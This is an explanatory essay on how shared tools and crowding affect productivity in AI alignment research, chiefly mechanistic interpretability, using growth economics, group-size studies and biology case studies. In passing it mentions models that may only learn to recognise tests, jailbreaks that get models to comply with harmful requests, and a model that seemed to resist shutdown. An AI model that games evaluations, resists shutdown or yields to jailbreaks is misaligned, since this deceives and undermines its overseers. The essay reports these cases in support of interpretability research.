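# Shared tools and infrastructure in crowded AI alignment research: when more researchers make each other more productive

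## What alignment researchers share, and why crowding is a concern

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to keep them doing so as the systems become more capable. Their work is part of a somewhat wider field, technical AI safety. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a yearly catalogue of that field, defines safety as technical work intended to stop future AI systems from having large unintended bad effects on the world. Much of this work is experimental. Researchers train models, examine their internals, test them and try to change how they behave, increasingly using software, models and tests that others built.

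An agenda is a line of research that several people, not necessarily with the same employer, pursue with a common problem, methods and standards of success. A typical entry in the Arb Research catalogue gives the agenda's "theory of change" (how the work is supposed to make AI safer), some of the people involved, the standing criticisms, the funders, recent outputs and an estimate of how many full-time researchers work on it. Agendas differ considerably in size. For sparse coding, a way of breaking a model's internal states into simpler pieces, Arb Research estimated 50 to 100 full-time researchers and listed 44 outputs. For mild optimisation, which tries to build systems that settle for a good enough result instead of maximising, it estimated 10 to 50 and listed four outputs. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry, so these figures are rough.

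Researchers who join a large agenda can use tools that others have already built, but they also find other people working on the problems they had in mind. Whether crowding helps or hurts them depends on which effect is larger. Mechanistic interpretability is the best case to study because it has grown very fast and has the most developed shared tools in alignment research.

### The growth of mechanistic interpretability

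Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by finding the computations inside it. Developers choose how a network learns but not what it learns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model passing every behavioural test may only have learned to recognise tests. Looking inside the model might show whether it has. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) counts a network as understood only if the knowledge lets someone predict what the network will do or achieve some other practical goal.

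In July 2025, the host of a podcast by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, estimated that mechanistic interpretability had grown from "probably a handful of people" five years earlier to potentially hundreds. The host was interviewing Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's team in the field. Publication counts have also risen. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, sorted the papers at five leading AI conferences by topic and found 13 on mechanistic interpretability in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. The total number of accepted papers grew more slowly, from 12,121 in 2023 to 19,800 in 2025, so the topic's share rose from about one paper in 930 to one in 200. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) used a narrower search, for the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" in the Scopus database, and found 3 publications for 2022, 9 for 2023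 and 23 for 2024. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, a proposal for a third workshop on the subject, reports that the second, at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, drew more than 600 people.

Some of this growth is a change of name. Researchers in language processing and computer vision were studying the insides of networks well before 2020, and Barez and colleagues describe how these scattered communities gradually came together under the newer term. The "handful" therefore leaves out people who were doing related work under other labels. Dividing the paper counts by the headcounts also wouldn't give a meaningful output per researcher, because the headcounts are too loose and cover different years, and a paper is a poor unit of progress. The figures do show that many more people now work under one heading, with methods in common, than did a few years ago.

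According to Wiblin, the host of the interview, Nanda thinks the field is probably too popular relative to other alignment research, though it still needs people. Nanda did much to build the field, so his view is a reason to take crowding seriously.

### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model contains billions of fixed numbers, called parameters, which it learned in training. When it processes a text, it combines the parameters with the text by simple arithmetic, layer after layer, and each layer produces a long list of new numbers called activations. Anyone who has the model on their own machine can read all the activations, but nobody knows in advance what they mean.

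Suppose a user asks a model for help getting into a neighbour's email account, and a researcher wants to know whether the activations carry the information that this request is harmful. It seldom works well to look for a single neuron, one position in the list, whose number is high for harmful requests and low otherwise. Sharkey and colleagues review many findings that single neurons respond to several kinds of thing at once, so a neuron that is active for the email request might also be active for chess notation.

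A linear probe avoids this problem by using the whole list. The researcher labels a set of harmful and harmless requests, runs them through the model and saves the activations. A simple statistical method then finds a weight for each position in the list, so that the weighted total is high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. To classify the email request, the researcher computes its total and checks whether it is high or low. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare probes to thermometers because they take a reading without changing the model. Nanda told 80,000 Hours about tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round a model's refusals. The models often complied, but a probe could still detect from their activations that the request was harmful. However, a probe can also detect information that is present in the activations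 but that the model doesn't use.

The probe also requires the researcher to know what to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. An SAE is a small network trained on a very large number of saved activations, without labels. It learns to rewrite each list of activations as a combination of a few directions (fixed patterns across the whole list) from a large dictionary. Training rewards the SAE both for rebuilding the original activations accurately and for using few dictionary entries, which are competing goals. Each entry is called a latent, and researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept. The email request might activate one latent for passwords, another for neighbours and a third for intrusion. The SAE does not name its latents, so a person, or more often another language model, has to look at the texts that activate a latent most strongly and guess what they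 have in common.

Training a probe for one concept takes little computing, and most researchers can do it in an afternoon once they have the labelled examples. Training a full set of SAEs on a large model takes a lot of computing, and the results are sensitive to how the training starts and to several settings that need tuning. Anyone who studies the same model at the same layer can use a finished SAE, but it is of little use to someone working on a different model. The number of researchers who benefit from one group's SAEs therefore depends on how many others have chosen the same model.

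### Six kinds of shared infrastructure

Shared infrastructure covers the libraries, open models, trained components, datasets, benchmarks and computing services that many researchers use. They remove different costs.

| Kind | What a newcomer gets | Cost it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Library | Working code for common operations, such as reading or altering activations | Programming time |
| Open-weight model | Parameters that anyone can download, inspect and alter | Access, and the computing needed to train a model |
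| Trained component | An SAE, say, that someone has already trained on a particular model | Computing |
| Dataset | Examples with labels, such as harmful and harmless requests | Time spent collecting and labelling, and some of the work of deciding what counts as success |
| Benchmark | A fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them | The work of deciding what counts as success |
| Computing service | Remote use of machines that can run a large model | Access to hardware, and the cost of owning it |

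Sawant and Krejčí single out TransformerLens, a library that Nanda originally developed. Standard machine-learning software is built mainly to train models quickly and gives little help to someone who wants to stop a trained model halfway through a sentence and change one of its activations. TransformerLens lets a researcher save, alter, delete or swap activations while the model runs. Without it, each newcomer would have to write and debug code to do this before running a first experiment.

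Lack of access to models is a different kind of obstacle, because effort alone may not overcome it. Researchers outside the company that owns a closed model usually cannot see its activations, even if they pay. Open-weight models remove that barrier. According to Wiblin, Nanda gave the example of an investigation into why a model seemed to resist being shut down. The team read the model's written reasoning, varied the instructions and concluded that the model was confused about what its user wanted. Nanda said anyone with a good open model could do this kind of research. Few people own machines that can run very large open models, but a computing service can run them on researchers' behalf.

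Deciding what counts as success takes considerable work in this field, and that work is easy to overlook. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often judge an interpretability method by whether its results look plausible, and they place evaluation and safety benchmarks among the field's most pressing open problems. A group that has trained a new kind of SAE has to show that it beats the old kind. If the group invents its own test, it has to defend the test as well as the method, and readers cannot easily compare the result with anyone else's. A common benchmark settles how to measure success for every group at once, though it may settle it wrongly. Much of a benchmark's value to one researcher comes from other people having reported scores on it, whereas a software library would be useful even to its only user.

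### Returns, crowding and critical mass

Most of these things are non-rival goods, meaning that one person can use them without leaving less for others. A thousand people can download the same SAE. Computing services are the exception in the table, because a processor running one researcher's experiment cannot run another's at the same time, so a popular service needs more machines or a queue. The attention of experienced supervisors is also rival.

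Publishing a library or an SAE also creates a positive externality, a benefit to people who do not pay for it. It saves other researchers the months that the author spent building it. Economists expect people to supply too little of anything with this property, because they weigh their effort against only the small part of the gain that they receive themselves.

Crowding, by contrast, is the fall in output per researcher that comes from duplicated work and from using up the best problems. Two groups that train nearly the same SAE in the same month, each unaware of the other, produce little more than one group would have. If researchers choose sensibly, the early ones take the questions that are important and tractable, and later arrivals choose from what remains.

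It can be hard to tell duplication from useful checking. In a well-known experiment that Nanda described to Wiblin, researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model even gave train directions to Rome when asked how to reach the tower, so its knowledge seemed to have changed. Later work found that the edit could override the old fact without removing it. After a passing mention of the tower, the model might answer "Rome" when asked where Barack Obama was born. It was useful for a second team to go over the same ground in this case, so only overlap that teaches nobody anything should count as crowding.

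Comparing these effects requires two measures of output. Average output is the total divided by the number of researchers, and marginal output is what one more researcher adds to the total. Suppose ten people working on an agenda produce 20 useful results a year, and twenty people would produce 30. Average output falls from 2 to 1.5, but the ten newcomers add only one result each, on average. A newcomer who counts the results with their own name on them will probably see about 1.5 and feel reasonably productive, though the others would otherwise have done a third of that work. Marginal output is harder to observe than average output, but it is the measure that matters when deciding which agenda the next researcher should join.

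Increasing returns are the opposite case, in which output per researcher rises as more researchers join. A good tool alone is not enough to cause this. If the imaginary agenda gets a library that doubles everyone's output, ten people produce 40 results and twenty produce 60. Average output still falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3, as the group doubles. For returns to increase, the benefit to each person has to grow with the size of the group, and fast enough to outweigh the effect of crowding. This condition can be stated exactly with a simple model.

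The first question about a crowded agenda is whether its members gain more from shared infrastructure than they lose by working on the same problems. The second is whether there is a critical mass, which can mean two things. One is the number of researchers above which shared infrastructure saves more time than it takes to build. A library that takes one person a year to write and saves each user a month reaches that point at twelve users. The other is the number above which output per person starts to rise. An agenda can pass the first number without reaching the second. In the imaginary agenda, the library would be well worth writing for either ten people or twenty, but average output would still be lower with twenty.

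## A model of tool costs and crowding, with numbers

The model below compares what N researchers on an agenda produce with and without a shared tool. Each researcher has one year of working time per year. The model is illustrative, and its round numbers are not measurements of any real agenda.

### Research time with and without a shared tool

Without a shared tool, each researcher spends a fraction c of the year making their own tools, such as code for reading activations, and the rest doing research. If c is 0.5, 100 people working on an agenda do 50 researcher-years of research each year.

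With a shared tool, each researcher spends a smaller share of their time, s, learning to use it. Somebody also has to write the tool, fix its bugs and keep it working with new models. This work takes F researcher-years every year, however many people use the tool. Total research time is therefore N(1 − s) − F. With 100 researchers, s = 0.1 and F = 10, that leaves 90 − 10 = 80 researcher-years for research.

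Twice the research time will usually produce less than twice the results, because of crowding. The model represents this by raising research time to a power λ (lambda) between 0 and 1:

Output without the shared tool = [N(1 − c)]^λ

Output with the shared tool = [N(1 − s) − F]^λ

If λ is 1, there is no crowding, and doubling research time doubles output. Doubling it multiplies output by about 1.68 if λ is 0.75 and by about 1.41 if λ is 0.5. The units of output are arbitrary, so only comparisons between figures are meaningful.

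### Where the exponent comes from

The exponent comes from the economics of growth. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected to models in which a larger research effort always made an economy grow faster, because the records of industrialised countries showed no such pattern. He proposed a modified model, whose central equation Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call the Jones law of motion. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, writes it in roughly this form:

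New ideas per year = ν × H^λ × A^φ

H is research labour, A is the stock of existing ideas, and ν is a constant. The exponent λ reflects the effect of researchers working at the same time. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the number of new ideas, which Jones attributes to duplication. The exponent φ reflects the effect of earlier work. It is positive if past discoveries make today's researchers more productive, and negative if the easy discoveries have already been made and the remaining ones are harder. Jones compares the negative case to a pond in which each fish is harder to catch than the last.

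Jones's λ strictly covers only duplication. The model here describes a single year and also uses λ to account for good problems being used up. This is a simplification, because an agenda can run out of easy problems even if nobody joins it. *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones* gives an example from his work with Nick Bloom and others. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

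Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, call duplication the "stepping on toes" effect and distinguish accidental duplication from races. Two researchers may find the same improvement to inkjet printing without knowing of each other, or two firms may knowingly run parallel programmes because only the winner gets the patent. Alignment researchers rarely compete for patents, but they do compete to publish first, which could also lead them to duplicate work.

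λ is hard to estimate. Jones and Williams derive a rough lower bound of about 0.5 for the United States by multiplying the estimated return on research and development (at least 30%) by its share of output (at least 2.2%) and dividing by the growth rate of productivity (1.25%). They mention an earlier estimate of about 0.2 but doubt it, partly because it relied on patent counts. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) pooled the published estimates, and Erdil and colleagues summarise the result as fairly strong diminishing returns.

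Erdil and colleagues also explain why such estimates are fragile. Somebody studying chess programs could count only the people who build the leading engines, or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a new field the narrow count can grow far faster because it starts from a lower base, so the choice of count changes the estimate. They report that often no measure of research effort fits the data significantly better than assuming that λ is zero, which would mean effort made no difference. An estimate for an alignment agenda would face the same problems with much less data. The value of 0.75 used below is just the midpoint between Jones and Williams's lower bound and no crowding.

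### The break-even size and the peak

The shared tool is worth having if it leaves more time for research than it takes away:

N(1 − s) − F > N(1 − c), which simplifies to N > F/(c − s)

With F = 10, c = 0.5 and s = 0.1, the break-even size is 10/0.4 = 25 researchers. Each user saves 0.4 of a year, so 25 users save the ten researcher-years spent on the tool. Crowding does not change the break-even size, because the tool affects output only through research time.

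Output per person is a different matter. When the agenda grows by 1%, its research time grows by more than 1%, because F stays the same and more people share it. Crowding then shrinks the resulting gain in output. Average output rises as long as total output grows by more than 1%, which requires that

λ × N(1 − s) > N(1 − s) − F, or N < F/[(1 − λ)(1 − s)]

With λ = 0.75, average output peaks at 10/(0.25 × 0.9), or about 44 researchers. Beyond that, sharing the fixed cost among more people no longer makes up for crowding.

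| Researchers | Average output, own tools | Average output, shared tool, field pays | Added by one more researcher, shared tool, field pays | Average output, shared tool, outsider pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.334 | not feasible | not feasible | 0.520 |
| 25 | 0.266 | 0.266 | 0.359 | 0.413 |
| 44 | 0.231 | 0.288 | 0.289 | 0.359 |
| 100 | 0.188 | 0.267 | 0.226 | 0.292 |
| 200 | 0.158 | 0.235 | 0.187 | 0.246 |

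If the agenda adopts the tool at 25 researchers, that number is a critical mass in both senses, because the tool becomes worth using and output per person starts to rise. But it rises only about 8%, from 0.266 at 25 researchers to a peak of 0.288 at 44, and falls back to 0.267 by 100. Even the peak is below the 0.334 that ten people achieve with tools of their own. Crowding in this model begins with the second researcher, so the smallest agendas are always the most productive per person. Output per person declines as an agenda grows, and the shared tool reverses this only temporarily.

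Output per person can rise after adoption only if the peak lies above the break-even size, which requires (1 − λ)(1 − s) to be smaller than c − s. The values above meet this condition, since 0.225 is smaller than 0.4. If λ were 0.5 instead, the peak would be at about 22 researchers, below the break-even size of 25, and output per person would never rise. The cost of the tool, F, does not affect this condition. Doubling F to 20 only moves the break-even size to 50 and the peak to about 89.

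### When an outsider pays for the tool

Now suppose that someone outside the agenda pays F, as Google DeepMind did when it trained and published the SAEs called Gemma Scope. Researchers still spend a tenth of their time learning to use the tool, but they bear none of the cost of building it. Total output is [N(1 − s)]^λ, and its ratio to output without the tool is

[(1 − s)/(1 − c)]^λ = 1.8^0.75, or about 1.55

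Output per person is therefore about 55% higher at every field size. A lone researcher produces 0.924 instead of 0.595, and each member of a group of 100 produces 0.292 instead of 0.188. But average output now falls with each added researcher, without rising first, because the initial rise came from sharing a fixed cost that the outsider has removed. Each doubling of the field lowers average output by 16%, the same as if everyone made their own tools.

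Easier entry alone does not produce increasing returns, just as the library that doubled everyone's output did not in the imaginary agenda. But the outsider's gift may attract people. Suppose 20 researchers make their own tools and produce 0.281 each. After the gift they produce about 0.437 each, which makes the agenda more appealing. If people keep joining until there are about 117 researchers, the average falls back to 0.281. The gift has still done a lot of good, because total output is nearly six times as high, even though a typical member produces no more than before.

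This is compatible with a standard result in economics. Jones argues that ideas lead to increasing returns because they are non-rival, but the increasing returns in his argument apply to workers and ideas together. In his example, a company that makes computer chips can double production by building an identical second factory and doubling its workforce, without inventing the chip a second time. If the design is unchanged, output per worker stays the same. If the company also improves the design, production more than doubles.

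A tool that never changes is like the unchanged design. In Jones's model, output per person rises with population in the long run because a larger population has more researchers, who add more ideas for everybody to use. For output per researcher to rise with the size of an agenda in a similar way, newcomers would need to improve the tools that everyone else uses.

### Tools that improve as people join

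Newcomers might fix bugs in a library, adapt it to another model or publish SAEs that others can reuse. We can represent this by multiplying each person's output by N^β, where β (beta) measures how quickly the tools improve as the field grows. If an outsider still pays the fixed cost, average output is proportional to N^(λ + β − 1), so it rises as N grows only if β is greater than 1 − λ.

With λ = 0.75, β has to exceed 0.25. Each doubling of the field must then raise each person's productivity by more than 19%, since 2^0.25 is about 1.19. If an agenda grows from 25 people to 200, other people's contributions would have to make each researcher at least 68% more productive to keep average output per person from falling.

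Smaller improvements still help. If β is 0.1, each doubling makes researchers about 7% more productive and the average falls by 10% instead of 16%. If the agenda pays for the tool itself, improvements by entrants also move the peak, which is now at

N = F(1 − β)/[(1 − λ − β)(1 − s)]

With β = 0.1, output per person rises until the agenda has about 67 members, and with β = 0.2, until it has about 178. When β is 0.25 or higher, output per person has no peak.

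β probably wouldn't stay the same as an agenda grew. The first users of a library probably find its worst bugs, leaving mostly minor ones for later users. Contributions also take work to review. If F grew in proportion to the number of users, every researcher would in effect lose a further fixed share of their time, and adding researchers would not reduce that share. A computing service that needs another machine for every few users is roughly in this position.

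### Joining an agenda whose average is falling

A newcomer should choose an agenda by marginal output, so a falling average is not in itself a reason to stay away. Suppose two agendas produce equally valuable results. One has 100 members, a shared tool that the members pay for, and an average output of 0.267, which is falling. The other has 20 members who make their own tools, and an average output of 0.281. One more researcher adds about 0.226 to the larger agenda and only 0.211 to the smaller, so the newcomer should join the larger one, even though its average is lower and will fall further as a result. If the larger agenda had no shared tool, one more researcher would add only 0.141 to it, and the smaller agenda would be the better choice.

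The comparison can easily go the other way. An agenda of ten people without a shared tool gains about 0.251 from an eleventh, more than the larger agenda gains from another member. But if results in the 20-person agenda were worth 10% more, the newcomer should go there. People disagree about the value of alignment agendas by far more than 10%, so judgements about value will often matter more than crowding.

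In Jones and Williams's model of commercial research, however, each firm takes the productivity of research as given and ignores the duplication that its own entry causes, so it expects to earn the average product. A new PhD student does much the same when they judge an agenda by how many papers its members publish. As a result, too many people join agendas where the average product is well above what one more person adds.

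### Why too few tools get built

Suppose an agenda has 100 people in ten laboratories of ten, and no shared tool. Building one would save each laboratory four researcher-years a year (0.4 per member) and take its builder ten. No laboratory would build the tool for its own use, although the ten together would save 40 researcher-years a year.

Their total output is 18.8 without the tool and 26.7 with it. They could split the work of building it equally, each contributing one researcher-year and saving four. But once the tool is public, a laboratory that contributed nothing can use it too, so each would do best if the other nine built it. Economists call this a free-rider problem. Because of it, the break-even size of 25 applies to the builder as well as to the agenda. A laboratory that considers only its own benefit won't build the tool unless it has more than 25 researchers.

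Larger laboratories do not entirely solve the problem. A laboratory with 30 members would spend ten researcher-years on the tool and save 12, so it would build it. But suppose an improvement takes two researcher-years of work a year and saves every user 5% of their time. It would save the whole agenda five researcher-years a year but the laboratory only 1.5, so the laboratory would not make it. Its published tool may therefore work well for its own projects but lack features that most outside users want.

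The loss from having too few people build tools can be large compared with the loss from crowding. In the agenda of ten laboratories, ten people who switched to building and maintaining the tool would raise total output by about 7.9, or 0.79 each, while one more ordinary researcher would add 0.141. When people choose their work by average output and personal benefit, too many will tend to do research in the crowded agenda and too few will tend to build tools for it.

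Jones and Williams compared similar forces in commercial research. Inventors receive only part of the value of what they invent, and later researchers build on their work without paying, so firms invest too little. Duplication and the profit from replacing a rival's product push firms to invest too much. In a typical calculation with λ at 0.75, an economy should spend 14.4% of its output on research and development but spends only 6.6%. Firms spend too much only if λ is low and interest rates are high. Paying inventors the full value of their inventions would raise spending by 140%, while making firms account for duplication would lower it by 25% when λ is 0.75.

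These proportions do not carry over directly to free research software, because its developers receive no payment from users, whereas firms sell their inventions. Developers may still gain citations, a reputation and job offers, and a laboratory may find it easier to hire people who already know its tools. These rewards probably favour releasing new tools over maintaining existing ones. In the model, F is an annual cost, so a tool that nobody maintains soon stops saving researchers time.

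### Group size in university research

Two large studies have measured how research changes with size, though neither measured alignment agendas. *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size* (Kenna and Berche, 2010) scored university research groups by applying England's funding formula to their grades in the UK's 2008 Research Assessment Exercise. Work in the top grade counted fully, work in the next grade counted for three sevenths, and work in the grade below that counted for one seventh. England multiplied this score by group size to decide funding, so the score is something like average output, adjusted for quality.

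In applied mathematics, scores rose with size among the smaller groups and then levelled off. The 45 groups ranged from one person to about 80. Kenna and Berche fitted two straight lines to the data and found that the slope changed at 12.5 researchers, plus or minus 1.8. The two lines accounted for about 74% of the variation in scores.

They attribute this to conversation. Five people can form ten pairs and ten people can form 45, so the number of possible exchanges per person grows with the group. Each member therefore benefits more as the group grows, as increasing returns require. But one person can keep up a serious exchange with only so many colleagues. Beyond that number, the group splits into subgroups, and further growth adds little to each member's work.

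| Subject | Groups | Size at which the gains weaken | Critical mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | 37 | 4 or fewer | 2 or fewer |
| Applied mathematics | 45 | 12.5 | 6.2 |
| Biology | 51 | 20.8 | 10.4 |
| Physics | 42 | 25.4 | 12.7 |
| Medical sciences | 82 | 40.8 | 20.4 |
| Computer science | 81 | 11.3, 32.5 or 49.1 | 5.6, 16.3 or 24.6 |

Kenna and Berche describe the critical mass in the last column as the size below which a group is vulnerable in the long run, but they did not observe groups failing below it. They calculated when an extra member would do more good in a smaller group than in a large one, and in their model the answer is always half the size at which the gains weaken. *Statistics of statisticians* (2011), a follow-up using the same model, reports finding no threshold above which quality starts to improve, only an "upper critical mass" above which further growth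 improves quality more slowly. *Academic research groups* (2015), a later review, notes that several citation-based studies found no evidence of a critical mass.

Good groups may also grow because they attract money and strong applicants. Kenna and Berche accept that this happens but argue that it is not the main cause. If it were, they say, quality and size should rise together until the score reached its maximum, with no earlier bend in the line. This argument is rather weak, because a successful department may stop growing when it runs out of posts or office space, and that could also produce a bend. The study compares different groups at one time rather than following each group as it grows, so it cannot settle the question.

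The results are hard to apply to alignment for other reasons too. Members of a university group work in the same place, whereas members of an agenda may work for a dozen employers and never meet. The limit on conversation also does not apply to software. Most importantly, the assessors graded each group's own work, so two groups in different cities could both score highly for nearly the same good research. The study therefore measures some benefits of working together but not duplicated work, which is the main drawback of a crowded field.

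For computer science, Kenna and Berche found three possible answers that fit about equally well, which they take as a sign that the field contains several kinds of work with different patterns. Alignment research probably does too. For pure mathematics they found a gentle rise with no bend, and they note that one or two people write most of its papers. One ideal group size may not suit both training SAEs and proving theorems about agents.

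### Citations in very large fields

Whole fields can suffer from a shortage of attention as well as duplication. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed about 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations in Web of Science, covering 241 subjects from 1960 to 2014. They measured a field's size by the number of papers published in it each year.

As fields grew, the ranking of their most-cited papers changed less from year to year. Chu and Evans listed the 50 most-cited papers in each subject every year and measured the correlation between one year's ranking and the next, where 1 means the order stayed the same. The predicted correlation was 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one with 100,000. The top papers also received a larger share of citations. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% received 8.6% of citations when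 the field published about 10,000 papers a year and 16.7% when it published 100,000. The share going to the less-cited half of papers fell from nearly 44% to slightly above 20%.

New papers in larger fields were also less likely to change the field's direction. Chu and Evans used a measure of disruption that is positive when later papers tend to cite a paper without citing the work it was based on. About 49% of papers were disruptive when a field published 1,000 a year, 27% when it published 10,000 and 13% when it published 100,000. The papers that did become famous did so sooner in larger fields. For successful papers from 1980, the median time to reach the top 0.1% was nine years in a field with 1,000 papers a year and less than one year in a field with 100,000.

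Chu and Evans suggest two reasons. Overloaded readers and reviewers understand new work by relating it to papers they already know, so authors have an incentive to stay close to those papers. New ideas also compete for attention, and none holds it long enough to spread gradually from reader to reader. Both reasons concern attention, which is rival. If they are right, λ may itself fall as a field grows. The model above keeps λ fixed, so its results for very large agendas would then be too optimistic.

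Large fields also tend to be old, so age might explain part of the pattern. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, say they cannot rule this out directly. After they adjusted for subject and calendar year, a tenfold increase in papers was associated with a rise of 0.09 in the year-to-year correlation, about as much as 15 years of ageing. The headline figures of 0.25 and 0.74 imply a rise of nearly 0.25 for each tenfold increase, so the adjusted effect is little more than a third as large. They also followed individual authors and found that the same person cites the most famous papers somewhat more often when the field is larger, which makes it less likely that the pattern comes only from newer researchers having different habits.

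A stable list of famous papers also may not mean slow progress. Chu and Evans point out that the most-cited paper in molecular biology dates from 1976 and has ranked first every year since 1982, yet the field has advanced considerably in that time. The paper describes a shared tool, a method for measuring the amount of protein in a sample, and biologists cite it because they use the method. If most interpretability researchers cited the same library every year, the citation data would look just as static, even if the library were helping them make discoveries quickly.

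Finally, alignment agendas are much smaller than these fields. The 100 conference papers on mechanistic interpretability in 2025 were a tenth of the smallest field size in the figures above. But they competed for reviewers and readers with about 19,700 other papers at the same conferences. If the problem in large fields is a shortage of attention, the growth of AI research as a whole may hurt interpretability researchers more than the growth of their own agenda.

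## Cell collections and engineered mice: causal evidence from biology

Kenna and Berche could not show that size itself improved a group's score. Measuring the effect of a shared tool is just as hard, because scientists don't choose at random which of their tools to share. In two cases from biology, research materials became easier to get for reasons that had little to do with their quality or popularity. Economists have used both cases to estimate how easier access affects later research.

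### Why biologists need cell libraries

A biologist who wants to build on a published experiment often needs the same cells. The original author may be slow to send them, may ask for co-authorship, or may not want a rival to check the result. The cells may also be misidentified. In the 1970s Walter Nelson-Rees and colleagues documented that HeLa cells, which came from Henrietta Lacks's cervical cancer, had contaminated dozens of widely used cell lines. Furman and Stern (2006), in *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants*, point out that a scientist could believe they were studying healthy lung cells from a male embryo when the cells were really Lacks's.

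A biological resource centre authenticates the cells and microbes that scientists send it, stores them for decades and distributes samples to other laboratories. The largest, the American Type Culture Collection (ATCC) in Virginia, holds more than a million materials and sends out more than 250,000 a year. Checking cell lines thoroughly has the same free-rider problem as building a shared tool, but ATCC can spread the cost over all its users.

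In a later version of the same paper, Furman and Stern (2010) measured whether a deposit at ATCC leads other scientists to build more on a discovery. Biologists who use a cell line normally cite the article that first described it, so citations give a rough record of use. Articles whose materials ended up at ATCC averaged 11.1 citations a year, while similar articles in the same journals averaged 3.5. But selection could explain much of this gap. Scientists are more likely to deposit cells they expect others to want, and others might have used those cells just as much without ATCC.

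### Three collections that moved

To separate the effect of ATCC from that of the cells' quality, Furman and Stern looked for materials that had arrived there for reasons unrelated to their quality. The Salk Institute and Sloan-Kettering, two American research centres, each gave up a bank of tumour-related materials in the early 1980s because of institution-wide funding problems. A third collection moved in 1994, after Adi Gazdar, who ran it, left the National Cancer Institute for a job in Texas. Researchers had already been sharing each collection informally, so the transfers made existing access easier and more reliable.

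Furman and Stern linked these materials to 108 articles and paired each one with the most closely related article they could find in the same journal and year. They then used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period.

Suppose an article about a cell line received 10 citations a year before the line moved to ATCC and 9 a year afterwards. Scientists cite most articles less as they age, and over the same years the paired article fell from 5 citations a year to 3, a drop of 40%. Without the move, the first article would probably have fallen to about 6. It received 9, so the move raised its citations by about half. The method works even though the first article was always more popular, because it compares each article with its own past. But it assumes that, without the move, the citations of both articles would have changed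 in the same proportion.

The real calculation also adjusts for each article's age and for the calendar year. Furman and Stern's main estimate is that citations rose by 125% after the materials reached ATCC. The estimate falls to 68% if the deposited articles are allowed to have their own trend, and to about 60% if the calculation drops the paired articles and relies only on the timing of deposits. Selection also had a large effect. When the calculation estimates selection and deposit separately, the deposited articles started with a citation rate 112% higher than their pairs, and the deposit added a further 71%.

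Furman and Stern found no clear rise in citations during the nine years before a transfer. There should have been one if rising popularity had caused the transfers. Citations were about 40% higher in the first years after a transfer and more than 125% higher by the tenth. However, 102 of the 108 articles belong to the two collections that moved in the early 1980s, so something else that made tumour research more popular at that time could account for part of the effect. Pairing each article with one on a similar subject gives some protection against this.

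When ATCC listed an article in its catalogue, citations to the same authors' other articles on closely related work rose by 75%. Those other articles should have lost citations if scientists had simply switched to citing whichever article ATCC listed.

The additional citations came from a wider range of institutions and countries. The number of institutions citing an article for the first time rose by 98%, and the number of countries by 91%. Articles outside the top journals gained more than those in them (116% against 71%), perhaps because readers had less reason to trust the cells they described until ATCC had checked them. The 2006 version also found a smaller effect for more expensive materials, which suggests that even modest fees deter some users.

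Furman and Stern estimated that depositing a material cost at most $10,000, or between $244 and $1,033 for each additional citation, compared with about $2,900 per citation for funding new research. On these figures, a funder would get more citations per dollar by paying to make existing materials available than by paying for another project. Furman and Stern acknowledge that they had no direct measure of how productive the research was.

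### DuPont's terms for engineered mice

The second case concerns mice that scientists engineer to study disease. Three techniques were important in the 1990s. Knock-out mice have a particular gene switched off. Onco mice carry an added gene that makes them prone to cancer. Cre-lox mice have a gene switched off only in a chosen tissue, such as the liver. Patents covered all three techniques. The University of Utah never enforced the patent on knock-out mice, but the chemical company DuPont controlled the other two patents and enforced them.

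*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) describes DuPont's terms, which required academics to report their progress to the company every year, accept limits on passing mice to colleagues, and give DuPont a share of the revenue from any resulting commercial product. According to The Scientist's *Ongoing Battle Over Transgenic Mice*, a researcher named Rajewsky, who had made a mouse at a European university, had to fill in a DuPont form each time a colleague asked for one. A laboratory could try to create its own mouse line instead, but this took at least 18 months and might still infringe the patent.

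After years of complaints from academics, the US National Institutes of Health reached agreements with DuPont on Cre-lox mice in July 1998 and on Onco mice in July 1999. The agreements let academics use the mice under a simple, free licence. The Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit mouse repository in Maine, would supply them for a small fee. Murray and colleagues compared these mice with others whose terms of access had not changed.

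| Type of mouse | Number in the study | Access before the agreements | Access afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cre-lox (treated) | 28 | DuPont licence or informal exchange | Jackson Laboratory, simple licence |
| Onco (treated) | 102 | Jackson Laboratory, but users without a DuPont licence risked a lawsuit | Jackson Laboratory, simple licence |
| Knock-out (comparison) | 1,895 | Open | No change |
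| Spontaneous mutation (comparison) | 146 | Open | No change |

As with the cell lines, an article describes each mouse and later users cite it. Murray and colleagues collected about 432,000 citations up to 2006. After the agreements, citations to the mice they covered rose by 30% relative to the others, with a rise of 22% in the early years and 43% later.

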